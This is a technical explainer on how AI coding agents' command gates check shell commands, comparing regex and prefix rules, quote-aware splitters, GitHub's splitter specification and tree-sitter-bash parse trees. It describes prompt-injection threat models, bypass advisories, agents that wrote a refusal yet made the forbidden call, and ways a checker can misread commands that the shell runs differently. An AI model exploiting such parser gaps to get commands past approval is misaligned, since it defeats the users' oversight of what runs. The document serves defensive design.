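# Parsing shell commands with tree-sitter to check what AI agents run

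## How an agent's shell command is checked and run

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model work on a software project by reading files, proposing edits and running tools until the task is complete. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Agents do much of this work through a shell, which interprets a line of text as commands and runs them. The usual shell on Linux is Bash. A shell command can list a directory, delete it, or send its contents to another machine, so agents have a command gate that checks proposed commands before the shell runs them. The gate decides whether a command may run, needs a person's confirmation, or may not run.

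To decide, the gate has to work out what the text means. Many gates now do this with a parser, a program that uses a grammar to work out the structure of a text. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight production coding agents. Five of them use tree-sitter, a parser generator for which a Bash grammar exists. The other three use a hand-written parser, a library for splitting quoted text, and a set of regular expressions.

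### From the model's text to a running program

The model itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation of a shell tool that developers can offer to the Claude models, describes the exchange. The model replies with a structured block that names the tool and holds the command as a string. The developer's application runs that string in a Bash process of its own and returns the output to the model with the next request. Suppose a user wants to know how long a file of release notes is. The input part of the model's block might be:

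```
{"command": "wc -l \"release notes.txt\" 2>/dev/null"}
```

Here `wc -l` counts lines, and `2>/dev/null` discards error messages. The backslashes are part of JSON, the block's data format, and the application removes them when it decodes the block. This leaves the plain text `wc -l "release notes.txt" 2>/dev/null`, which has not run yet.

The gate takes this text and returns allow, ask or deny. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a common arrangement that sorts commands into three groups. A denylist holds commands that must never run, an allowlist holds commands that may run without asking, and everything else goes to an evaluator, usually the user but in some products a second language model. Rules can overlap, so their order matters. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first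 match even if a later rule is more specific. A rule that denies every `aws` command blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command. The line count needs no rule, because `wc` is in a built-in set of read-only commands. If Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it asks.

"Ask" is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Chen and Lin cite a figure that users approve 93% of command requests, and conclude that the ask-list largely becomes a second allowlist. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. But each needless question leaves the user with less attention for a dangerous command later, so a gate that asks about every `wc` isn't obviously safer than one that asks less often.

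If the checker allows a command, the agent passes it to a shell. All eight agents in Li's study pass the approved string rather than the structure their checker derived from it. Seven start `/bin/bash` or `/bin/sh` as a child process, and Roo Code runs the string inside its terminal shell. The checker and the shell therefore interpret the same text separately, and only the shell's interpretation determines what runs. Li concludes that the checker's decision applies only to the command as the checker interpreted it. If the shell interprets the text differently, it runs a command that the checker did not approve.

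A command's effect also depends on the state of the shell it runs in. Anthropic's developer tool keeps one Bash process alive across calls, so a directory change or a variable from one command still holds for the next. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts a separate process for each command, but a directory change in the main session carries over as long as it stays inside the project or a directory the user has added. A gate that judges paths therefore needs the current directory, because `release notes.txt` identifies a file only relative to that directory.

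### What Bash does with the text

According to the *Shell Operation* page of GNU's Bash manual, the shell reads the input, breaks it into words and operators, parses these into commands, expands them, sets up redirections, executes the commands, and optionally waits for the result.

The shell first splits the command into tokens. A space ends a word, and characters such as `|`, `;` and `>` begin an operator, unless they are quoted. The line-count command yields six tokens: `wc`, `-l`, `"release notes.txt"`, `2`, `>` and `/dev/null`. The file name is a single token and keeps its quotation marks. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires each token to contain exactly the characters of the input, including quotes and substitution marks, and the shell to perform no substitution while it recognises tokens (The Open Group, 2024).

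Parsing then groups the tokens into commands. The example is a simple command, meaning one program name with its arguments, assignments and redirections, and no operator joining it to another command. By contrast, `cd docs && wc -l "release notes.txt"` is a compound command line, meaning command text that joins several simple commands with pipes, semicolons, logical operators, grouping or control flow. This term is broader than Bash's "compound command", which GNU uses only for loops, conditionals and groups. Those constructs open with a reserved word or control operator and close with a matching one.

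Next comes expansion, the replacement of variables, substitutions, wildcards and similar forms by their values. GNU's *Shell Expansions* fixes the order:

1. brace expansion, which turns `{a,b}` into two words;
2. home-directory tildes, variables, arithmetic and command substitution, from left to right;
3. word splitting;
4. filename expansion, which replaces a pattern such as `*.txt` by the matching names;
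5. quote removal.

When Bash expands a command substitution, it runs the inner command and inserts its output, so the inner command can have effects before the outer command starts.

Word splitting acts on the results of expansions, unlike the earlier step that cuts the command into tokens. If the variable `f` holds `release notes.txt`, then `wc -l $f` looks for two files, `release` and `notes.txt`, whereas `wc -l "$f"` looks for one. According to GNU's page, only brace expansion, word splitting and filename expansion can increase the number of words, apart from a few forms such as `"$@"` that stand for whole lists. So a checker can't see the value of an ordinary variable in double quotes, but it can still count the arguments.

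The line-count command contains nothing to replace, so at this stage the shell makes only the last change, removing the quotation marks around the file name.

Bash then handles redirections. It connects the program's error output to `/dev/null`, which discards whatever it receives, and removes the operator and its target from the argument list. Bash also expands the target, as GNU notes, so the name of a file that a command will overwrite may depend on a variable.

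Assignments in front of the program name also stay out of the arguments. In `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, the setting goes into the environment of `npm`. According to the *Bash Reference Manual*, the shell sets assignments and redirections aside, expands the other words, and takes the first remaining word as the command name. The program name can therefore come from an expansion. A line with no program name can still matter to a checker, because its assignments change the shell itself and, in a long-lived session, persist into the next command.

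Bash still has to find the program. For a name without a slash, GNU's *Command Search and Execution* prescribes a search among shell functions, then among the shell's built-in commands, then through the directories in the `PATH` variable. What the gate has in front of it is therefore the name `wc`, which need not lead to the `wc` that a rule's author had in mind. If the search succeeds, Bash starts the program and passes it the argument vector, or argv, the final list of strings that a program receives when it starts:

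```
argv[0]  wc
argv[1]  -l
argv[2]  release notes.txt
```

The shell has removed the quotes and the redirection. This list doesn't show whether the space in the file name came from double quotes, single quotes, a backslash or a variable. Many different command lines produce the same argv, and the behavior of `wc` depends on that argv and on the environment and open files it gets from the shell, not on how the line was written.

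When a command has several lines, a gate parses all of them before any run. Under POSIX, however, a shell that reads its input as a program executes each complete command before it tokenises the next. By the time the shell reaches line three, the first two lines may have changed the directory, the variables, or the meaning of a command name.

### Which shell will run it

All of this describes Bash, but an agent may use another shell. `sh` refers to a standard more than to one program. On Debian and Ubuntu, `/bin/sh` is dash, a smaller shell that lacks many of Bash's additions. The Open Group's standard lists `[[`, `function` and `select` among the words that a shell may treat as reserved. Bash reads `[[` as the start of a test, which has its own grammar up to the closing `]]`, while dash looks for a program named `[[`. A checker that parses a command with a Bash grammar and then passes it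 to `/bin/sh` can therefore misjudge what will run.

Code for Zsh, the default shell on macOS, looks almost the same as Bash code. But by default Zsh does not split unquoted variables into words, so `wc -l $f` from the earlier example finds its one file. Zsh also has prefixes that Bash lacks. Claude Code strips one, `noglob`, before matching rules but leaves another, `nocorrect`, in place.

PowerShell, common on Windows, is a different language from Bash. For example, a backtick opens a command substitution in Bash but is the escape character in PowerShell. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code parses PowerShell separately, ignores case when matching names, and resolves common aliases, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem` also covers `ls` and `dir`. The operators `&&` and `||` separate commands only in PowerShell 7 and later.

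The checker must therefore know which shell will receive the text. The surest way is for the agent to start a fixed shell by its full path and use a matching grammar. An agent that types into whatever terminal the user has open doesn't control which shell receives the command. The research has mostly covered only a few shells. Li compares checkers with GNU Bash 5.2, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restrict their command checker, *CARE*, to Bash and sh on Linux.

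### Why the gate cannot presume good commands

One reason to check an agent's shell commands is that models make mistakes. A command meant to delete build files may name their parent directory instead, and the shell will delete that.

The other is that somebody else may have chosen the command. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as repository files, build logs and issue reports. An instruction in such text can steer what the model proposes next, an attack called prompt injection. Li's threat model gives the attacker control over the untrusted text and also over files, symbolic links, Git metadata and scripts inside the project. Chen and Lin also assume that the attacker knows all of the gate's rules, which is realistic because teams often keep those rules in the same Git repository as the code. Chen and Lin put the trust boundary at the gate. An attacker may control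 everything before it, including the model, and everything behind it carries out what the gate lets through.

A model's own refusals do not always prevent forbidden tool calls. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents wrote a refusal but made the forbidden call anyway. In Li's benchmark of ten models, 62 of 90 attack runs reached their target when no gate was in place.

A model's mistake will seldom take the one form that the checker misreads, but an attacker will look for that form. Li counts 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval, 58 of them across ten mainstream agents and 113 in a single open-source agent, OpenClaw. Advisories record reported flaws rather than actual attacks, but they do show that people are looking for ways to bypass approval. Liu and colleagues note that reliably exploiting a published 2025 flaw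 in Claude Code's read-only check required untrusted content in the model's context, so an attacker had to steer the model into writing a command that the checker would misread.

### Three questions about one command

The parser's job is to use the shell's grammar to identify which commands the text contains. In the line count example, it finds one simple command with two arguments and a redirection. Because it works on the text before expansion, it can show where a variable appears but not what value the variable will have.

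A checker also needs to know what each command would do, and no shell grammar contains that information. Recognizing that `wc` only reads, for example, requires knowledge of `wc` itself. Some familiar inspection tools will write a file or start another program when given certain documented arguments. Li assembled 55 such cases and gave them to all eight checkers, each under a policy that permitted only inspection. Every checker approved some of them, from 9 for the strictest to 47 for the most lenient. A better parser would not have changed the result in cases where the checker had already split the text into the right commands and words.

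If the judgement is wrong, what the command can reach depends on its sandbox, the operating system's limits on the running process, regardless of the command's text. A lecture on agent permissions at UT Austin similarly separates what an agent can touch from when it must ask. Anthropic calls the sample allowlist check attached to its developer tool "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" and says the real control is to run the whole session in a container or virtual machine. Liu and colleagues likewise offer their checker as an addition to a sandbox. When Li ran 55 cases inside Codex CLI's read-only sandbox, with no allow rules configured, none left a lasting change on the file paths that Li monitored.

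## What text matching catches and what it misses

A gate can also compare a command's text with its rules without using a parser. Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Visual Studio Code, the code editor Zed and JetBrains' agent Junie all let users write such rules, though some split the command into parts first and match each part.

A text rule can match commands its author did not intend, or miss ones they did. With an allow rule, an unintended match lets a command run without review, and a miss means the user is asked to approve the command. With a deny rule, an unintended match blocks legitimate work, and a miss leaves the command to whatever other rules apply.

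### Substrings and regular expressions

The simplest rule looks for a string anywhere in the command. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the documentation for agents in Visual Studio Code, gives the sample rule `/dangerous/`, which makes any command containing that word wait for approval. That includes `git commit -m "Remove dangerous default"`. The rule can't distinguish a program name from a file name or a message meant for people.

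Regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, can narrow the match. Zed's *Tool Permissions* recommends marking word boundaries, so that `\brm\b` matches "rm" but not "storm". The pattern still matches `docker run --rm hello-world`, because a word boundary follows the hyphens, although `--rm` there only makes Docker remove the command's own container afterwards.

A more careful pattern describes the whole command. JetBrains' *Action Allowlist* offers this one for `git show` with a single argument:

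```
^\Qgit show \E[^\s;&|<>@$]+$
```

`^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and end of the line, and `\Q` and `\E` enclose literal text. The bracketed part accepts any characters except whitespace and the seven listed symbols. Excluding whitespace limits the command to one argument, and excluding `;`, `&` and `|` prevents anyone from chaining a second command. The other four symbols would allow redirections, variables and similar shell features.

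This strictness also rejects some harmless commands. It rejects `git show --stat HEAD` because the command has two arguments, and `git show HEAD@{1}`, which shows the commit that was checked out one step earlier, because it contains an `@`. Replacing the brackets with `.*`, which matches anything, would allow both commands but also every separator that the brackets exclude.

Anyone writing a pattern also has to know exactly which text the gate will test. According to Google's *Policy engine*, the rule documentation for Gemini CLI, a `commandRegex` applies to the JSON form of the tool call. `^` therefore matches the start of the JSON text, so Google advises against using it. JSON also adds a backslash before each quotation mark in the command, so a pattern copied from a terminal, such as `git commit -m "Fix typo"`, won't match.

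### Prefixes and wildcards

A prefix rule checks only the beginning of a command. These rules are easy to write, and an agent can propose them. When a user approves `npm run build`, Visual Studio Code can save those words as a prefix that also matches the same command with other arguments.

Small differences in a rule change which commands it matches. In Claude Code, `Bash(ls *)` requires a space after `ls`, but `Bash(ls*)` doesn't, so it also matches `lsof`, a different program. The `*` matches any text, including spaces. `Bash(git log *)` covers one Git subcommand, but `Bash(git * main)` covers every subcommand and any options before it, as long as the command ends in `main`. Those options include one that makes Git start another program. According to Anthropic, Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules with a `*` before the subcommand.

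Prefix rules can miss commands because of ordinary variation in how people write them. A rule for `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, because an option separates the two words. Anthropic warns against rules such as `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, which is meant to restrict downloads to GitHub. The rule doesn't match commands that use `https`, put an option before the address, or hold the address in a variable.

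Operators cause a different kind of error. Suppose one gate allows any text that starts with `git log`, and another first splits the text at every `;` and `&&`, wherever they appear, then applies the same rule to each piece.

| Command | What Bash runs | Prefix rule | Naive splitter with prefix rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git log --oneline -5` | one command | allows | allows |
| `git log --oneline -5; date` | two commands | allows, missing `date` | asks about `date` |
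| `git log --grep="fix; test"` | one command | allows | cuts inside the quotes and asks about `test"` |
| a comment line, then `git log --oneline -5` | one command | asks, because the text starts with `#` | asks, for the same reason |

`date` is harmless, but the prefix rule would have allowed any other second command too. The splitter catches `date`, but it also treats part of a search phrase as a command. With a deny rule for `rm`, it would block `echo "First copy; rm comes later"`, which only prints a sentence.

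Needless prompts like these also occur in practice. The README of runok, a permission checker that uses tree-sitter-bash, opens with two from Claude Code. In one, the model had put a comment above `git log --oneline -5`, and Claude Code warned about newlines that could separate commands. In the other, Claude Code warned about quoted characters in flag names when the model ran `git log --oneline -5 && echo "---" && git status`. That check exists because Bash removes quotes, so `"-5"` reaches Git as the flag `-5`, but here `---` is just a divider that `echo` prints. runok competes with Claude Code's built-in rules, and its README, for version 0.2.0, may describe an older version of Claude Code.

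### Tokenisers that respect quotes

A tokeniser splits text into words and keeps a quoted passage inside one word, so it does not treat the semicolon in `--grep="fix; test"` as a boundary between commands. Python's standard library includes such a tokeniser, documented in *shlex*. By default, its `split` function turns `git log; date` into `git`, `log;` and `date`. The `punctuation_chars` option makes the semicolon a separate token, but even then the documentation describes the result as "short of a full parser for shells".

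In the mode closest to a real shell, shlex also strips the quotation marks, which a gate needs to tell a literal semicolon from one that separates commands. With `punctuation_chars`, `echo ";" date` and `echo ; date` both yield the tokens `echo`, `;` and `date`, although the first prints a semicolon and a word and the second runs two commands.

Line breaks disappear too, because shlex treats them as whitespace, so two commands on separate lines come out as one command with more arguments. Eric Sunshine, who wrote the shell parser in Git's test-checking tools, notes in its source that a newline separates commands in shell and so must be its own token.

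Tokens make prefix rules more exact. According to OpenAI, Codex CLI compares its rules with a list of arguments rather than raw text, so a rule for `git` has to match a whole word. Each list has to belong to a single command, so when a script joins several commands, Codex first splits it with tree-sitter if the script is simple enough.

### A splitter written down precisely

A hand-written splitter tracks quotes and cuts only at operators outside them. According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, Gemini CLI splits the chain, compares each part with the permitted prefixes, and blocks the whole line if any part fails. The list of separators has to be complete, because the splitter will treat a command after an unlisted separator as more arguments to the previous command. Anthropic lists seven for Claude Code: `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and newlines.

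GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* sets out a splitter rule by rule. The GitHub Agentic Workflows team derived the draft, version 1.1.0 of July 2026, from a parser already in production. That parser supplies command names to the permission handler of the Copilot SDK, GitHub's toolkit for building on its Copilot agent. The specification defines three functions:

- `splitOnPipelineOperators` cuts the text into segments at `&&`, `||`, `|`, `;` and line breaks. It doesn't cut inside single quotes, double quotes or `$()`, or at a line break that follows a backslash.
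- `extractCommandName` finds the program name in one segment. It removes leading assignments, steps over `!`, braces and words such as `then` and `do`, and returns the next word. If the segment starts with a redirection or a structural keyword such as `for` or `done`, it returns nothing.
- `extractCommandNamesFromPipeline` applies both functions to the whole text, drops empty results and removes duplicate names.

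Take this line, which counts repeated names and then prints a message:

```
LC_ALL=C sort names.txt | uniq -c && echo "done; sorted"
```

The splitter produces three segments, and the quoted semicolon causes no cut. After removing the assignment `LC_ALL=C`, the parser returns `sort`, `uniq` and `echo`.

The permission handler then requires a matching rule for each name. If there is only one name, the handler can also accept a rule for an exact command such as `ls /tmp`. If there are none, it denies the command unless a rule matches its exact full text.

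The parser can return fewer names than there are commands. It removes duplicates, so `ls docs && ls src` yields only `ls`. It also drops any segment it can't name, so a non-empty list may still be incomplete. A stricter parser would return such a segment as "unknown" and let the gate refer the whole line to a person.

Comments also cause false alarms. The specification has no rule for them, so a comment line above `git status` yields the names `#` and `git`. Unless the handler has a rule for `#`, it refuses a harmless command.

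All three functions must return a normal value for any input, even malformed text. For `echo "hello`, the parser returns `echo` and doesn't report the missing closing quote. GitHub also requires the handler to deny text that the parser can't interpret, but a handler that receives only a list of names can't detect the missing quote.

The specification covers testing more thoroughly than comments. It requires at least 15 tests: four for splitting, five for names, four for the two combined, and two for malformed input. It also calls for test vectors (stored inputs with their expected outputs) in JSON, so that implementations in different languages can run the same set. The team generates some from a model of the splitter's states, such as "inside single quotes". It derives others by changing inputs in ways that should not affect the names, such as adding spaces, a leading assignment or a trailing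 redirection.

These expected outputs come from the specification, which came from the code. If every implementation passes, the implementations agree with one another, but Bash may still split the text differently.

A command's name also doesn't show whether the command writes a file. In the redirection test, `wc -l notes.txt` and `wc -l notes.txt > count.txt` both yield `wc`, but only the second writes one. Gemini CLI handles redirections separately and by default asks about them even when a rule matches the command. GitHub's security notes say integrators must not treat a name or an empty list as permission, or skip the permission rules because a line has no operators.

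### Why text rules grow into parsers

Each fix to a text rule adds a piece of shell grammar to the checker. The checker has to track quotes so that it can ignore a separator inside them. To skip comments, it has to recognise where a comment can begin, because the `#` in `issue#12` is ordinary text.

Quotes can also nest. In `echo "Today is $(date "+%A")"`, a quoted string contains a command substitution, which contains another quoted string. A checker that switches between "inside" and "outside" at each quotation mark would place `+%A` outside the quotes. A correct checker has to track every level of nesting. A regular expression in the strict mathematical sense can't do that for unlimited depth, so GitHub's splitter keeps a depth counter for `$()`.

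Comparing program names is also difficult because Bash removes quotation marks before it looks up a program, so the same name can be written in several ways. The checker has to undo the quoting as Bash would to cover them all with one rule. By then it has found where each command starts and ends and recovered the words, which is most of what a parser does.

Parsers other than tree-sitter can also work. In Li's syntax tests, the hand-written parser in the agent Continue approved 3.7% of policy-breaking commands, about the same as most of the tree-sitter checkers. The two checkers based on tokens and regular expressions approved 55.8% and 44.0%. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports a survey by Adversa AI that also singled out Continue and judged string-matching guards structurally unsound.

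### Where text matching is enough

For some jobs, an occasional miss does little harm. A text rule can mark every command containing `git push` for later review, where a false match only adds a line to the log. Text rules also work well as reminders. In Gemini CLI, a rule can include a `denyMessage`, which is shown to both the model and the user. runok's sample configuration includes a message for forced Git pushes that suggests `--force-with-lease`, which guards against overwriting other people's work.

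Short patterns are easy to audit because a user can read and test them. Junie has a button for checking a command against the list, and Zed has a rule tester. Zed recommends using it, since a typo in a deny pattern blocks legitimate actions.

A raw-text rule also doesn't need a grammar for the shell in use. Visual Studio Code parses zsh and fish commands with the Bash grammar, and Microsoft warns that this can miss differences in syntax. A user can set `matchCommandLine` to apply a rule to the full line instead, and the match works the same way in any shell.

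Speed is a weaker argument for text matching, because parsing is also fast. In Li's benchmark, the Roo Code gate, which works on tokens, took about 2 milliseconds per task. Li's own checker, which compiles each command into a structured plan, took 1.28 milliseconds. A language model acting as judge took about six seconds.

Text rules are most useful for stopping honest mistakes, which usually come in a command's ordinary form. Anthropic says that deny rules in Claude Code cover the form Claude usually produces and are not a security boundary around the program. No list will cover every destructive command, as Chen and Lin stress, but a few rules can cover the worst accidents. Zed has built-in rules, which no setting can override, against recursive deletion of the root, home, current and parent directories. It checks them against both the raw text and each separate command, so an error in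 splitting the line does not by itself disable them.

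## How tree-sitter-bash turns a command into a tree

Tree-sitter generates a parser from a language's grammar. The parser turns text into a syntax tree, a nested structure with a typed node for each part. tree-sitter-bash is the grammar for Bash.

### From a grammar to a parser

The grammar is a set of rules in a JavaScript file. One rule defines a pipeline as statements joined by `|` or `|&`, and another defines a command as a name with optional arguments. Tree-sitter generates a parser in C from this file. Debian's *tree-sitter-bash* source package contains 1,083 lines of JavaScript and 352,182 lines of C. Nearly all of the C is generated tables that specify the parser's next step for every combination of state and token.

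The method is called LR parsing. The parser reads tokens from left to right and keeps the pieces it has found on a stack. At each token it either shifts, which puts the token on the stack, or reduces, which replaces the top few items with one node of a larger type. Take this line, which lists the Git commits with "fix" in their summary and then prints the first five lines of a file:

```
git log --oneline | grep fix; head -5 "my notes.txt"
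```

The parser shifts `git`, `log` and `--oneline`. The next token, `|`, can't be an argument, so the parser reduces the three words to a `command` node. It then shifts the `|` and parses `grep fix` in the same way. The semicolon can't continue the pipeline, so the parser reduces the two commands and the `|` to a `pipeline` node.

Ordinary LR parsing needs exactly one possible step at each point, but shell syntax sometimes allows more than one. After `LANG=C TZ=UTC`, the text might end or a program name might follow, and the two cases have different trees. Tree-sitter handles this with generalised LR parsing, which splits the stack into two versions, continues with both, and drops a version once a token doesn't fit it. If both remain, precedence values in the grammar decide between them. Debian's *programs.txt*, a copy of some of the grammar's tests, includes a case with two assignments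 followed by `j --k`. Its expected tree has one `command` node that contains both assignments, the name `j` and one argument.

Grammar developers can also rewrite a rule to remove a conflict. Tree-sitter's developers did this in the Bash grammar by folding the rule for a sequence of statements into the rules that used it, which removed one of two competing reductions.

### The hand-written scanner

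Some of Bash's syntax doesn't fit into grammar rules at all. A here-document passes lines of text to a command as its input:

```
sort <<END
pear
apple
END
```

The writer of the command chooses the word `END`, and the closing line has to repeat it. LR grammar rules can't require two arbitrary strings to match. tree-sitter-bash therefore includes a handwritten C scanner, which stores the opening word and looks for a line that repeats it.

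The parser also passes the scanner a list of the token types that would be valid at the current position. Max Brunsfeld explained in a commit message for Tree-sitter that he used this list for unquoted words. His scanner accepts a `}` inside a word only where a `}` wouldn't be valid as the end of a variable expansion. He inferred this rule and others "from experimenting with bash". The project's README also lists the Bash manual page, the POSIX standard and a shell parser in Go as references. tree-sitter-bash therefore reconstructs Bash's syntax independently and shares no parsing code with the shell that will run the command.

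### A parser made for editors

Tree-sitter supports incremental reparsing, which keeps a code editor's tree current while somebody types. When the text changes, the editor gives tree-sitter the old tree and the position of the edit, and the parser reuses the parts that the edit doesn't affect. A command gate receives a finished command each time, so it passes no old tree and gains nothing from this feature.

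Editor use has shaped the Bash grammar since the project began (Tree-sitter, 2017). The package includes syntax-highlighting rules, and an April 2019 fix for here-documents followed by pipes addressed a bug report from the Atom editor's shell package. The bash language server, which adds features such as "jump to declaration" to many editors, also uses this parser.

Code in an editor is incomplete most of the time, so an editor's parser must return a tree even for broken text. Accuracy also matters less in an editor, because a misparse usually causes only a wrong colour or a failed jump. The tree-sitter-bash project keeps a file of known failures, about 24 kilobytes long, beside the script that parses its example files. A gate can ask the user when the parser reports a failure, so a wrong tree without any error is worse. One of the grammar's own tests expects three plain numbers from `echo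 1 \ 2 \ 3`, but Bash passes the second and third with a leading space, because a backslash makes the space part of the word. The difference doesn't matter in an editor, which would colour both readings alike, but a gate that compares arguments exactly should refer the command to a person when it finds a backslash before a space.

### The tree for one command line

This is the full tree for the example, with the text of each word on the right:

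```
program
├─ pipeline
│  ├─ command
│  │  ├─ command_name
│  │  │  └─ word             git
│  │  ├─ word                log
│  │  └─ word                --oneline
│  ├─ |
│  └─ command
│     ├─ command_name
│     │  └─ word             grep
│     └─ word                fix
├─ ;
└─ command
   ├─ command_name
   │  └─ word                head
   ├─ number                 -5
   └─ string
      ├─ "
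      ├─ string_content      my notes.txt
      └─ "
```

The pipeline and the `head` command are both direct children of `program`, with the semicolon between them. Other parsers arrange the same line differently. FreeBSD's shell, for example, builds a separate node for "two commands separated by a semicolon", according to its *nodetypes*. A checker's rules about tree shape therefore work only with the parser they were written for.

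The name `list` is likely to confuse readers of GNU's manual, which uses "list" for pipelines joined by `;`, `&`, `&&` or `||`. Tree-sitter-bash produces a `list` node only for `&&` and `||`, so this tree has none.

The nodes `|`, `;` and `"` are anonymous, which means their type is the literal token from the grammar. Tree-sitter lets a program visit only the named nodes, which is convenient but hides the separators. An `&` after a command takes the same position as the `;` here but makes Bash run the command in the background. A checker has to visit all children to tell `&` from `;`.

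`-5` has the type `number` because the grammar's pattern for numbers allows a leading minus sign. Bash passes `-5` to `head` as text, like any other argument. A checker that accepts only `word` and `string` nodes as arguments would therefore prompt for approval of `head -5` unnecessarily.

Each node also records its position in the source. The `string` node covers bytes 38 to 52, including the quotation marks, and a checker gets the node's text by reading that range of the command. The text is still as the model wrote it, because tree-sitter doesn't remove quotes or replace variables with their values.

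### The nodes a checker needs

According to Tree-sitter's *Static Node Types*, the generated file `node-types.json` describes every possible node in a grammar. A gate needs only part of that list for everyday commands:

| Node type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `program` | the whole text | |
| `list` | statements joined by `&&` or `\|\|` | `cd docs && ls` |
| `pipeline` | statements joined by a pipe | `ls \| wc -l` |
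| `command` | a program name with its arguments and leading assignments | `TZ=UTC date` |
| `command_name` | the name within a command | `date` |
| `word`, `number` | unquoted text | `notes.txt`, `5` |
| `string` | double-quoted text, which may contain expansions | `"Hello $USER"` |
| `raw_string` | single-quoted text, which Bash leaves as it is | `'a $5 note'` |
| `concatenation` | adjacent pieces that form one word | `docs/"my notes.txt"` |
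| `variable_assignment` | a name with its new value | `TZ=UTC` |
| `redirected_statement` | a statement together with its redirections | `ls > files.txt` |
| `file_redirect`, `heredoc_redirect` | one redirection | `> files.txt` |
| `simple_expansion`, `expansion` | a variable | `$USER`, `${USER}` |
| `command_substitution` | a command whose output Bash inserts | `$(date)` |
| `process_substitution` | a command that Bash presents as a file | `<(sort names.txt)` |
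| `subshell` | commands that run in a copy of the shell | `(cd docs && ls)` |

A redirection can sit outside the `command` node it applies to. In the first section's example, `wc -l "release notes.txt" 2>/dev/null`, the `command` node ends after the file name. A `redirected_statement` node encloses both this command and a `file_redirect` node, which holds the descriptor `2` and the target `/dev/null`. Code that looks only inside `command` nodes would miss this redirection, and could approve a command that overwrites a file.

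Counting a redirection at both levels causes a different error. The parser module of *agent-code-lib 0.8.6*, a Rust library for building agents, adds the text of each `redirected_statement` and each `file_redirect` to one list of redirections, then searches that list for system paths such as `/etc/`. The text of a `redirected_statement` includes the command, so `cat /etc/hosts > copy.txt` triggers a warning about redirection to a system path, although it only reads from `/etc`. The syntax tree correctly separates the source from the destination, but the module searches their combined text.

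Since node text keeps its quotes, a checker has to work out the value of each argument before it compares the argument with a rule. How reliably it can do this depends on the node type. *longline 0.15.3*, a program that Claude Code can call to check a command before running it, sorts arguments into four groups:

- plain words;
- single-quoted strings;
- double-quoted strings without escapes, expansions or substitutions;
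- everything else, including concatenations, variables, escaped text and node types that longline doesn't recognise.

For the two groups of quoted strings, Bash passes on the text between the quotes unchanged, so longline can read it literally. It labels the last group unsafe because Bash may change that text before the program receives it. `"$HOME/notes.txt"` belongs to this group because it contains a variable. The label means that the checker can't be sure of the value, and the command may well be harmless.

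New versions of the grammar can add node types, and a checker that ignores types it has no case for can then miss part of a command. *bash-ast 0.8.21*, a Rust library built on tree-sitter-bash, defines one variant for each named node type and returns an error for any other. A gate can respond to that error by asking for approval. The gate's developers can also pin the grammar version and compare the old and new `node-types.json` before each update.

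### When the text doesn't fit the grammar

When the next token fits no rule, tree-sitter tries several repairs. It can insert a token that the grammar requires, which leaves a MISSING node of zero length in the tree. It can also create an ERROR node for text that has no valid place and continue from there. The parser assigns each repair a penalty and keeps the result with the lowest penalty.

For `git status )`, the parser can produce a normal `command` node for `git status` and put the stray parenthesis in an ERROR node. For `echo "hello`, it can insert the missing quotation mark, producing a tree with the same shape as the one for `echo "hello"`.

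Bash makes no such repairs. A Bash process started with either text reports a syntax error and runs nothing. After the unclosed quote, however, an open terminal session waits for more input and takes the next command as part of the string. This is another reason to stop broken text when an agent sends its commands to a long-lived session.

The more serious case is text that Bash accepts but tree-sitter-bash doesn't. The parser then repairs valid text, and the commands in the tree may differ from the ones Bash will run. Code that collects `command` nodes from this tree will still return a plausible list, with no sign of the repair. A gate should therefore withhold automatic approval whenever parsing has gone wrong.

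Tree-sitter's interface offers several checks, and they cover different things:

- The `parse` function returns no tree at all only in special cases, for example when the program hasn't loaded a grammar or a time limit has expired. A tree alone is no evidence of valid syntax.
- `is_error()` tests whether one particular node is an ERROR node. Called on the root, it can return false although there is an ERROR node further down.
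- `is_missing()` tests whether the parser inserted one particular node.
- `has_error()` tests a node and everything below it, for both ERROR and MISSING nodes.

The example in Tree-sitter's *Crate tree_sitter_bash*, the documentation of the Rust package, calls `has_error()` on the root straight after parsing. A gate needs to make the same call before it uses anything from the tree. An allowlist of node types can't replace this call, because a MISSING node has the same type as the token it stands for. For example, if the parser inserts a missing quotation mark, the allowlist accepts it as a real one.

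longline handles errors at two levels. If the root is an ERROR node, it marks the whole command "opaque", keeping the text but no structure. If an error fragment occurs within an argument, longline puts that argument in its unsafe group. This keeps more of the tree, which helps a gate that wants to explain its question to the user or apply deny rules to the intact parts. But the code has to deal with an error at every place where one can occur. For the decision to approve, one call on the root is simpler and leaves less to forget.

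When `has_error()` returns false, the text fits the tree-sitter-bash grammar. Bash may still parse it differently, so developers also have to compare the parser with Bash to find defects in the grammar.

### Other parsers for the same job

Tree-sitter is one of several tools that can parse a shell command into a tree. They differ in how closely they match the shell's own parsing, which programming languages can use them, and what they do with text they can't parse.

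shfmt is a formatter for shell scripts whose parser is a Go library. Martí (2016), in *nodes.go*, defines its tree as ordinary Go types, with a `File` that contains a list of statements. Programs in other languages can run shfmt as a separate process and receive the tree as JSON. *safecmd*, a Python package that checks commands against an allowlist, uses it this way and looks for commands inside pipelines, substitutions, subshells and here-documents. By default shfmt's parser returns an error for invalid syntax and no finished tree. Its documentation still warns that safecmd offers no protection against an adversary who tries to get round the checks, and no safety guarantees.

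bashlex is a Python library whose developers ported the parser of GNU Bash from C. It follows Bash's own grammar closely, but later changes in Bash reach it only when somebody ports them. It also leaves out some constructs. By default it raises an exception for these and for syntax errors.

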